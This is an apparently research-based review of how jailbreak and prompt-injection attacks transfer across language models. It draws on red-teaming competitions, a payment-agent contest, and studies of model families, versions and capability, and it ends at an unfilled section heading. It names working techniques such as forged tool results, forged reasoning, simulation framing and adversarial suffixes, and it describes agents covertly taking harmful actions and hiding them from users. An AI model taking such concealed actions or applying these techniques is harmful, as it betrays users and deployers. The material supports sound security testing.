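Researchers first saw attacks transfer between models in image recognition. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made changes to photographs that a person wouldn't notice but that caused an image classifier to mislabel them. Many of these photographs also fooled classifiers with a different design or different training data. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported a similar effect in chat models. They ran an automatic search on small open models for strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, would get the model to answer it. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models from several vendors. But Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried such strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently.

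The strings are also easy to filter, because they look like nonsense. Alotaibi and Ahmed (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 2026) added one string to 100 harmful requests for the small open model Vicuna-7B. The attack success rate rose from 7% to 32%, but a filter that looks for improbable text blocked all of these prompts. The same filter blocked none of the 100 prompts that a different search built from ordinary sentences. Much of the recent evidence on transfer between vendors concerns attacks that people wrote in readable language.

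### How to read a transfer matrix

Researchers usually report transfer in a matrix with one row per source model and one column per target model. In the invented example below, testers attacked three vendors' models, saved every attack that worked, and then tried each saved attack once on all three.

| Attacks found on | Number saved | Work on J | Work on K | Work on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 20 | 60% | 65% | 80% |
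| K | 100 | 5% | 60% | 70% |
| L | 200 | 0% | 20% | 65% |

The diagonal, from J–J to L–L, shows how often the attacks work again on the model they came from. The rates are below 100% because models answer with some randomness and some attacks first succeeded by luck. These rates are the right baseline for the other cells. For example, J's attacks work on K 65% of the time, which is at least as often as they work again on J.

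Each row shows how well one model's attacks work on the others, and each column shows how well the other models' attacks work on one model. The success rates in L's column are all high, and K's attacks work better on L than L's own do. This could mean that L shares the other models' weaknesses, or just that it is vulnerable to most attacks. A tester can check by sending L attacks that failed on both J and K. If 60% of those work on L, knowing that an attack worked on K raises its forecast success rate on L by only 10 points.

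To check whether two models resemble each other in particular, the tester has to allow for both the row and the column. A simple estimate is

expected rate = row average + column average − overall average.

If a row averages 50%, a column 70% and the whole matrix 40%, the expected rate in their shared cell is 80%. An actual rate of 80% would therefore be no evidence of a special similarity between the two models, even though it would look like strong transfer.

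A column's average depends on how many attacks came from each source. Of the 320 saved attacks, 17 work on J, or about 5%, but 12 of those 17 came from J itself. Excluding all attacks from J, the rate is 5 in 300, or under 2%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed show that a matrix of high success rates can misleadingly suggest that attacks transfer very well. They protected Vicuna with seven safeguards, one at a time, and searched for attacks on each protected version and on the unprotected model. They then tried all eight sets of 100 prompts on all eight versions. The success rates were between 49% and 79%, except in the column for the guard model, a separate language model that screens prompts and replies.

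Four of the seven safeguards had almost no effect on these prompts, so many of the supposedly different targets were nearly the same unprotected model. The target accounted for 97.7% of the variance in the matrix and the source for 0.7%, leaving under 2% for particular pairings and chance. Much of the target's share comes from the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. Without its column, the target accounts for 66.7% and the source for 8.5%. The experiment compared safeguards around one model, not models from different vendors, and the researchers ran this part only once. But the same mistake is easy to make when comparing vendors, and including an unprotected model in the matrix is a good way to catch it.

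### A prompt-injection competition with 13 models

The most detailed cross-vendor matrix comes from a prompt-injection competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They hid indirect prompt injections in material such as emails, web pages and code files. To succeed, an injection usually had to make an agent take a specified harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point, which real attackers rarely can.

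The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on the original 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. For models that can't read images, they used 2,449 of the attacks.

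| Attacks that had worked on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had broken the most robust model worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other vendors' models. Attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models in the reruns, never worked on Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also highlights this asymmetry.

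Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. A tester who reused only the 276 attacks from Qwen, a weak model, would have recorded a 0% success rate and wrongly judged Opus 4.5 safe in all 13.

The attacks from Opus 4.5 are much more useful for a first test of an unfamiliar model. Even at the lowest transfer rate, 44%, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is over 99% if their results are independent. If all ten failed, the tester would have good reason to think the new model is unusually robust, at least to known attacks.

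### Why attacks carry from robust models to weak ones

The asymmetry doesn't require any special similarity between models. Suppose that each attack has a strength and each model a resistance, and that

P(success) = σ(strength − resistance),

where σ is the same curve as in item response theory. Give a weak model a resistance of 0 and a robust one a resistance of 4. An attack of strength 1 then works on the weak model 73% of the time and on the robust one 5% of the time. An attack of strength 4 works 98% and 50% of the time. Attacks saved from the robust model are therefore mostly strong and work almost anywhere, while those saved from the weak model include many that are too weak for the other.

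Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks also differ in kind. They think an attack that overcomes strong safety training probably exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weaker models. Their matrix is consistent with this explanation, but also with attacks differing only in strength. Which explanation is right doesn't affect which attacks to try first, but it matters for predicting a new model's vulnerability profile, because a single scale of strength can't show which attack families will work on it.

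### What may exaggerate the asymmetry

Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the transfer rates. Suppose someone develops an attack on several weak models and then finds that it also breaks Opus 4.5. The researchers would record it as an Opus attack, and it would work when they ran it on the weak models because it was developed on them. The researchers removed exact duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so the same text could appear under several sources.

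Some participants reused their attacks. The researchers found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that present the agent's situation as a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the matrix partly reflects their habits.

The asymmetry may also partly reflect differences in the mix of scenarios. Opus 4.5's 44 attacks come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone broke it, and these were probably easier than the rest. Qwen's 276 attacks must come from at least 31 of the 41 scenarios, since each scenario contributed at most nine. Some of Qwen's attacks were therefore tried on Opus 4.5 in scenarios where no attack had worked on it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments on Vicuna, the choice of harmful request explained 69% of the variance in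 whether an attack succeeded. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

The attacks also didn't work reliably on their own source models. Dziemian and colleagues report that reruns succeeded at least 50% of the time on the Claude and GPT models, and at similar rates on some of the weaker models. Transfer rates of 44–81% therefore mean that the Opus attacks were little or no less effective on other vendors' models. But each attack was tried only once on each model, and with 44 attacks, a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

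Across all the saved attacks, the success rate ranged from 53% on Qwen3 VL to 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 rate corresponds to about 67 successes, at least 22 of which must have come from the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 itself. Excluding those 44, the attacks worked on it less than 2% of the time. None of the saved attacks were found on Gemini 3 Pro, so its 16% rate comes entirely from attacks found on other models.

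A column average can also rank the targets differently from a live attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest model in the competition, but its attack success rate in the reruns was 45%, below 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Its high rate in the competition came largely from tasks where the agent operates a computer through screenshots, on which attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time.

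Outside testers may get different results with the public data. The researchers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, and they run the full set on request. A tester who tried only the public attacks on a new closed model would be using prompts chosen because they had failed on similar models.

### An earlier and larger competition

Gray Swan had run a similar competition in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. This competition included direct attacks, in which participants talked to the agent, as well as prompt injections. The goal was to make the agent break its stated rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records.

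The organisers used a stricter judge to select up to five successful attacks for each model and scenario, then tried the resulting 4,700 attacks on other models. Attacks worked best on the model they were found on, and those found on robust models again transferred best. Weak models were again vulnerable to attacks found on many different models. Zou, one of the researchers behind both competitions, said in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that 15–50% of attacks transfer between models. The figure appears to come from the 2025 competition.

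An attack can still work on another vendor's models, but less often. One attack template from this competition, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 45–58% of scenarios on three Google models and in 33% on Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The organisers also measured how well a whole set of attacks transfers. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20–60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Repeated attempts would be expected to have this effect. If each attack has an independent 20% chance of working on a new model, ten attacks have an 89% chance of at least one success. A tester can therefore be nearly sure that some attack in a large collection will work on a new model without knowing which one.

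### Transfer ratios

In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well 13 jailbreak methods transfer between models. They created prompts for four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them on three targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B). Average success on the targets ranged from 3.7% for requests written in cipher to 43.4% for a method that searches for text to make the model begin its answer by agreeing.

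The researchers tried every prompt on the target, including those that had failed on the source, so these figures are not transfer rates in the sense used so far. They also calculated a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source. For three methods, the average ratio was above 1, which suggests that the attacks worked better on models they were not made for.

The highest ratio, 2.62, is for a method that splits a request into parts and disguises them. In the main tests, this method succeeded 49.5% of the time on DeepSeek-V3, 37% on Qwen2.5-7B, 15.5% on Llama 3 8B and 2.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an average of 26% across these four source models. Its average success on the three targets was 11.4%. If prompts from every source had succeeded equally often on the targets, the four ratios would be 0.23, 0.31, 0.74 and 4.57, with an average of about 1.5. Dividing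 by Claude's very low rate is enough to push the average ratio above 1, even when the method works less than half as often on the targets as on the sources.

A ratio far from 1 doesn't show how closely an attack is tailored to its source model. Two of the 13 methods only apply a fixed rewriting to the request, so their prompts should be the same whatever the source, yet their ratios are 0.42 and 1.32. Both values could come from differences in how well the source and target models resist the rewritten requests, so a tester should check the underlying success rates before interpreting the ratio.

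None of the three targets is a large commercial model, so the results mostly show how attacks carry over to small open ones. When the researchers ran the method with the best average transfer afresh on ten models, it succeeded 58% of the time on average, but that average is a poor guide to how it did on any one model. It succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of them, 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never on OpenAI's o1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max.

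### A payment agent where few attacks transferred

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, found much less transfer. The attacks came from a public contest in which participants tried to trick an AI banking agent into making forbidden payments. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of them on 14 recent models from eight companies, whether or not they had worked in the contest. Uchibeke's company sells a product that checks an agent's payments, but the results below are for models without it.

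At the contest's three middle levels, the agent was allowed to pay only one to three approved recipients, and an attack succeeded if money went to anyone else. Uchibeke tried each of the 2,809 attacks from these levels both with only the attacker's final message and with all of the attacker's messages in order.

| Form of attack | No model defeated | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six or more |
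|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final message only | 2,799 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All messages | 2,736 | 33 | 28 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

We can calculate an average transfer rate from the second row. The 73 successful attacks produced 130 successes. For each success, the attack could have worked on 13 other models, which gives 1,690 combinations. The attack worked in 160 of them, or about 9%.

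That is low compared with the competitions, but far above the attacks' overall success rate of 0.3%. A tester who knew that an attack had worked on one model would therefore have had a much better idea of what to try on the next.

Most of this transfer came from one technique, forging a result from the tool that checks recipients. The attacker's messages contained a forged result in 103 of the attacks. With all messages included, these attacks produced 111 of the 130 successes. They worked on seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba. None worked on the models from Anthropic, Google or Meta, or on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although a filter blocked some of the prompts sent to Astra.

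Forging tool results worked on seven models, but no single prompt worked on more than five. On those seven models, attempts succeeded about 15% of the time on average. A tester could reasonably prioritize forged tool results when testing a new payment agent, but would need several versions of the attack to test it properly.

The sample is smaller than it looks because all 140 successes at these levels came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and 67 came from a single session. Uchibeke also ran each attack only once per model and form.

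### Why the results disagree

The four sources of evidence used different attacks and counted success differently, which accounts for much of the gap between them.

| Evidence | Attacks tried on the targets | What counted as success | Success on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-model competition | Successful on the source | Harmful action, usually concealed from the user | 0–81%, depending on the two models |
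| 2025 competition | Successful on the source, confirmed by a stricter judge | Breaking the agent's rules | 15–50% |
| Jailbreak methods | All, successful or not | Harmful answer | 4–43%, depending on the method |
| Payment agent | All, successful or not | Payment to a forbidden recipient | 0.3% overall, 9% after a success on another model |

In the 13-model competition, attacks saved because they had succeeded were about five times as likely to work on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as attempts overall. On Opus 4.5, 2.5% of the saved attacks succeeded, compared with 0.5% of all attempts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of the saved attacks succeeded, compared with 8.5% of all attempts.

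In the payment results, the transfer rate depends heavily on what counts as a successful attack. At the highest of the three middle levels, the agent was allowed to pay one approved recipient. Of the 1,293 attacks from that level, 809 made all 14 models request a payment when Uchibeke sent only the final message. All 809 led to payments to the approved recipient, which the agent's instructions allowed. Counting any payment request as a success would mean that 63% of the attacks transferred to every model, even though very few attacks at this level sent money to anyone else.

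Requiring concealment has a similar but smaller effect. In the 13-model competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it well enough in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and met the other conditions in about a quarter of those. If the competition had ignored the agent's final reply, it would have recorded higher success rates and a smaller relative gap between the two models.

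Attack success also depends on the type of task. In the 2025 competition, prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in OpenAI's results for its newer GPT-5.6 models, which resisted direct attacks well but did worse against attacks that arrived through a tool. If chat attacks that work on one vendor's model fail on another's, that is weak evidence that the second model will resist attacks when used as an agent.

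The most successful techniques also differ between kinds of agent. Dziemian and colleagues listed the top three for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer, and only one technique appears on more than one list. The top techniques for different vendors overlap more. Forged reasoning, which imitates the model's own thinking, was among the top three for Claude models, GPT models and open-weight models. In the reruns, however, it worked 27% of the time, slightly less than the best techniques. The researchers suggest that the expected format for reasoning may differ between models. If so, a tester would need to adapt the prompt to each vendor even though the weakness is shared.

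### Newer models and old attacks

Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition regularly with new scenarios and models, because old attacks soon stop being a useful test. Recent Claude models resist Gray Swan's attacks much better than earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in Gray Swan's general test succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Anthropic reported 20% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, apparently on the same test.

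The success rates for rerun attacks in the 13-model competition are based on one try per attack, so they may understate a model's weakness. The rerun attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, but The Decoder reports success rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in a separate Gray Swan test.

Attackers who adapt to the target can also succeed where a fixed set of attacks mostly fails. Anthropic's automated attacker broke Opus 4.8 in over half of the coding scenarios, though it used different tasks and many more attempts than Gray Swan did. A tester who relied on Gray Swan's 5.5% could have skipped Anthropic's test.

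## Do family, version, size or internal similarity predict shared weaknesses?

In the 13-model competition, attack strength and target resistance alone could explain most of the transfer between vendors. A tester who wants to apply an older model's vulnerability profile to a new model needs a reason to think these two models in particular share weaknesses. The new model might process text in a similar way, belong to the same family, be the next version, or be about as capable. Each of these facts is useful only if including it makes the forecast more accurate.

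### Similarity inside the models

Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called a representation. Angell and colleagues tested whether models with similar representations are vulnerable to the same attacks. Two models' lists can differ in length, and numbers in the same position need not correspond, so the researchers compared which prompts each model represents similarly.

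They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its representation of each one about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they then found the 100 others with the closest representations, its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is

neighbour links that both models have / neighbour links that at least one model has.

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, they share 50 of 150 distinct links per instruction, so their similarity is 0.33. Agreement by chance would give about 0.005. The researchers rarely saw a value above 0.5, which requires agreement on about 67 of the 100 neighbours.

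To measure transfer, they applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and tried the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each of the 380 pairs of source and target, they measured how well a prompt's average harmfulness score on the source predicted success on the target. A prompt succeeded if at least one of ten responses scored 0.5 or more. Their measure of prediction is the chance that a prompt that succeeded on the target had a higher score on the source than one that failed. A value of 0.5 on this measure is no better than guessing.

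No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but dissimilar pairs could have weak or strong transfer. A tester therefore has good reason to reuse a model's record when similarity is high, but can infer very little from low similarity. As in the competition, differences in strength between attacks could explain strong transfer between dissimilar models. A tester who assumed that old attacks would fail because similarity was low could wrongly judge a model safe.

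The link between internal similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The researchers also chose the layer that predicted transfer best, so the link may be somewhat weaker for new models. Making two models more similar raised transfer between them, which suggests that similarity itself contributes to transfer.

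This measure requires access to a model's internals, so an outside tester can't compute it for a closed model. The nearest substitute is the behavioural map that Helm and colleagues built from models' answers.

### Models from the same family

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 open models using a different measure of internal similarity, computed from harmful prompts. The attacks were strings found by automated search, like those in Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). The rank correlation between similarity and attack transfer was 0.91 for pairs of models from the same family. It was −0.34 for pairs from different families, so attacks tended to transfer slightly less between the more similar models.

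The 0.91 correlation probably overstates how well similarity predicts transfer between related models. It comes from 26 pairs, with 15 in the Mistral family, ten in the Llama family and one in a third group. According to the published rates, attacks transferred at a higher rate within every Mistral pair than within any of the other 11 pairs. The Mistral models are also almost identical to one another on the similarity measure, while the limits reported for the other groups are lower. If every Mistral pair also ranks above the rest on similarity, that split alone would produce a correlation of about 0.73, even if similarity didn't predict transfer within any family.

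The researchers also used internal similarity to group models into families. They put Baichuan2 with the Llama models because its representations resemble theirs, although it comes from a different developer. A tester who knows only who developed each model can't reproduce these groups.

Attacks found on Hermes-2, a Mistral-based model, worked on its relative NeuralChat 75% of the time, but attacks found on NeuralChat worked on Hermes-2 only 13% of the time. Similarity can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. Wertheizer and colleagues therefore left Hermes-2 out of the main correlation. Including it lowers the correlation within families to 0.78.

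A simpler explanation, based on the full matrix, is that NeuralChat was vulnerable to attacks from every source and Hermes-2 resisted nearly all of them. The table, calculated from the published rates, compares attacks found on a target's Mistral-based relatives with attacks found on the 12 models outside that family.

| Target | Success of attacks from relatives | Success of attacks from other models |
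|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat | 73% | 74% |
| Zephyr | 57% | 56% |
| Starling | 54% | 44% |
| OpenChat | 49% | 42% |
| Mistral | 32% | 27% |
| Solar | 21% | 16% |
| Hermes-2 | 13% | 13% |

A family relationship between models added about four points on average, while the targets' rates differed by as much as 60 points. A tester who knew only that a new model was based on Mistral would have had little idea whether to expect a rate near 13% or near 73%.

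The largest gains were for Starling and OpenChat, whose representations are nearly identical. Attacks found on Starling worked on OpenChat 73% of the time, and attacks found on OpenChat worked on Starling 78% of the time. These rates are close to the 77% and 75% for attacks used on the same model they were found on, so each model's attack results would have predicted the other's weaknesses well.

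Other studies also found that knowing a model's family adds little to predictions. *JailBound* (2026) tested attacks developed on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B against other models. The attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and between 41.2% and 56.3% on small open models from Meta, Google, Mistral and 01.AI. They succeeded less often on three closed models, from 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In these results, success depended more on whether the target was a small open model than on whether it was a Qwen model.

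*Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorted attacks by their behaviour into a grid of 625 cells. It measured the overlap between two models as the number of cells in which both failed, divided by the number in which at least one failed. Three Claude models had overlaps of 0.48 to 0.55 with one another, and 0.53 to 0.56 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The highest overlap, 0.69, was between the Meta and Mistral models. A tester would have learned at least as much about one Claude model from another vendor's model as from a second Claude model.

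### A shared base model or a shared recipe

Models in the same "family" can be related in two ways. Some share a base model, which comes from a single run of pretraining, the long first stage of training. Others come from separate pretraining runs in which the vendor used similar data and methods. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a controlled experiment.

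The researchers started with 75 base models of one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of training data. The three differed only in the random choices made during pretraining. The researchers gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model didn't refuse.

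| What two models share | Correlation of results across prompts | A prompt that nearly always works on one does so on the other | A 10–20 point lead of one attack template over another is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75% | 2% |
| Training data only | 0.811 | 61% | 25% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% | 27% |

Models with the same base had nearly the same weaknesses, but models that shared only their training data were hardly more alike than models with different data. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for 67% of pairs with a shared base, but for only 27% of pairs with shared data and separate bases. So a tester who ordered attacks by their success on one model would often start with the wrong template on a model from a new pretraining run, even if the vendor had changed nothing else.

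The correlation of 0.779 between unrelated models looks high because almost every model refuses the plainest requests and complies with the strongest templates. On a subset of the prompts, Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request. The difference in correlation between pairs with a shared base and pairs with only shared data then grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Models with a shared base were vulnerable to the same combinations of template and request, beyond a general weakness to certain templates.

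Repeating a pretraining run didn't reproduce its weaknesses either. The researchers retrained one base model twice with the same data, data order and starting values, but on their own hardware. Pairs of models from different runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the figure for shared data than to that for a shared base. Tiny numerical differences during training apparently changed which prompts work.

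The training data had more influence on how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variation in average attack success rates between models, compared with 32% for the base model and 19% for the order of examples in the later training. These shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for training data runs from 12% to 70%), but they suggest that a vendor's earlier models may help predict a new model's overall rate even when they are a poor guide to which attacks will work.

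The experiment used very small models because repeating the pretraining of a large one is expensive. Its judge counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, and it missed many refusals. After an audit, the average success rate fell from 53% to about 28%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, pairs with a shared base were still more alike than pairs without one.

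Real products that share a base also differ in much more than the order of their training examples. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from a pretrained model inherit its vulnerability to jailbreaks, but fine-tuning can change the success rate a lot, as with Hermes-2 and NeuralChat. A shared base is therefore a good reason to try the same attacks first, but it is much weaker evidence that they will succeed equally often. Vendors often don't disclose whether a new model has a new base, so a tester may have to guess whether it shares its predecessor's.

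### Successive versions

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) studied one model from each of four generations of Google's open Gemma family, ranging from 7 to 31 billion parameters. An automated search looked for varied attacks on each model and kept the best one for each combination of technique, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran each search three times, then tried every saved attack on the other generations.

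Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the saved attacks drew a harmful answer from the generation they were developed for, compared with only 1.4% to 7.9% on other generations. These percentages include attacks that had failed on their own generation, so they aren't transfer rates. Of the attacks developed on Gemma 3, 33.7% succeeded on Gemma 3 and 2.4% succeeded on Gemma 4. Even if every attack that succeeded on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, the transfer rate would be only about 7%.

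Attacks from other generations avoided a refusal far more often than they produced a harmful answer. On Gemma 3, they avoided a refusal 44–46% of the time and produced a harmful answer 4.5–6.7% of the time. On Gemma 4, the figures were 14–18% and 1.4–2.8%. An earlier version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a success, which made transfer between generations look 6 to 16 times higher. A tester who relied on those figures would have expected old attacks to be a good test of a new version, even though most of them produced nothing harmful.

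The old attacks may have been less effective than sending harmful requests unmodified. When Mitra sent 400 unmodified requests, 11.3% succeeded on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4, higher than the old attacks' success rate on each model. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of requests. One likely reason for the old attacks' lower success is that the search had to fill its collection with many kinds of encoding, and a model may answer an encoded request without decoding it correctly.

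The search selected attacks for the generation it targeted, so some of the drop would appear between any two models. The study included no other vendor's models, so it can't show whether an older Gemma predicts a new one's weaknesses better than an unrelated model would.

The generations also didn't become steadily safer. The table gives average success rates for the attacks developed on each one.

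| Generation | Parameters | All attacks | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 34% | 83% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12% | 2% | 53% |

A tester who assumed that each version is at least as safe as the last would have underestimated the success rate of misinformation attacks on Gemma 3 by more than 60 points. If the tester had then used Gemma 3's results to plan tests of Gemma 4, they would have overestimated how well cybercrime attacks would work and tried them first, though almost none succeeded. Gemma 3's weakness on misinformation did partly carry over to Gemma 4.

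Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the models grew with each generation while the success rate fell, rose and fell again. Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 became less safe because it was the first generation that could process images, but Gemma 4 can also process images and its success rate fell. Changes in training data or safety training are equally possible explanations, and Google hasn't published enough detail to tell.

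With only three searches per model, these differences can't reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Gemma 2's rate ranged from 10% to 31% between searches, so its average is very uncertain. But Gemma 3's lowest rate was higher than any rate for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, and the unmodified requests also succeeded most often on Gemma 3. The rates for separate subjects are less reliable. A larger judge checked 46 answers that the main judge had labeled harmful and gave 34 the same label, including 18 of 21 on cybercrime but only six of nine on misinformation.

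### Capability and the strength of the attacker

A tester could predict a new model's ASR from its scores on ordinary benchmarks if more capable models were always safer. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a strong relationship between capability and safety once they also accounted for the attacker's ability. Their attackers were language models that wrote and revised jailbreak prompts. They tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target, covering 29 targets from the small Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3. For each combination, they used 50 harmful requests and up to four attack methods, and kept the highest success rate.

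They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark that covers many subjects. They converted each score p to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1, and defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

For each target, they then fitted the curve

ASR = σ(k × gap + b),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory, k sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and b is higher for targets that are easier to attack.

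The study's medians were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores 62% on the exam would succeed 68% of the time against a target that scores 40%, 31% of the time against one that also scores 62%, and 9% of the time against one that scores 80%.

The study fitted each target separately because vendors put different amounts of effort into safety training. Attackers had to be stronger to reach the same success rate against Llama 3 models. The study left four early Llama models, including Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, out of the overall trend because they were much more robust than their exam scores suggested. For the other 25 targets, capability alone explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate any attacker achieved.

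The curve also worked for some models from other vendors. Panfilov and colleagues combined the curves of the Qwen2.5 models, and the result closely predicted success rates on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that they had kept out of the fit. A tester may therefore be able to estimate a new model's overall ASR against this kind of attacker better from its exam scores than from its vendor.

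### Why the competitions found a weaker link

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates in their competition with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be a little more robust, but with only 13 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of this size (p = 0.3). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

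*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the earlier agent competition, reached a similar conclusion. It found some negative correlation overall but no consistent pattern among individual models, and newer models weren't reliably more robust than older ones. Letting a model reason for longer before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and OpenAI's o3-mini hardly at all.

These results are compatible with the capability-gap curve. Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker while holding the target fixed, so differences in safety training between targets couldn't obscure the relationship. The competitions compared different vendors' models against much the same pool of people. Suppose two targets match the attacker in capability, but one has the median b of −0.79 and the other, after heavier safety training, has −2.79. The attacker would succeed 31% of the time on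 the first and 6% on the second. Each target would still follow its own curve, but their equal exam scores wouldn't predict the difference.

The competitions also covered a narrower range of models, which tends to make any correlation look weaker. The jailbreak study's targets ranged from a model that can barely answer exam questions to some of the strongest of 2025, while the 13-model competition included mostly large, recent models. A correlation of −0.31 from only 13 models is also consistent with true values from about −0.7 to +0.3, so the competition doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

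The type of attack may matter too. A more capable model may be better at recognising that a user wants something harmful, which would help against jailbreaks but perhaps less against prompt injections, where the user's request is innocent.

Among models from the same vendor, whose training methods are probably more alike, the more capable ones were also more robust in the competition. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. These are only five models, and the Gemma results show that a more capable successor can be less safe. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

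A capability forecast gives only an overall rate for a particular attacker, so it can't fill in a vulnerability profile by attack family. It can help a tester judge when an old record is out of date. With the median curve, a target that scores 80% on the exam has a forecast ASR of 9% against an attacker that scores 62%. If a new attacker also scores 80%, the forecast rises to 31%, although the target hasn't changed.

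## Can a tester tell which model is deployed, and will the answer stay true?

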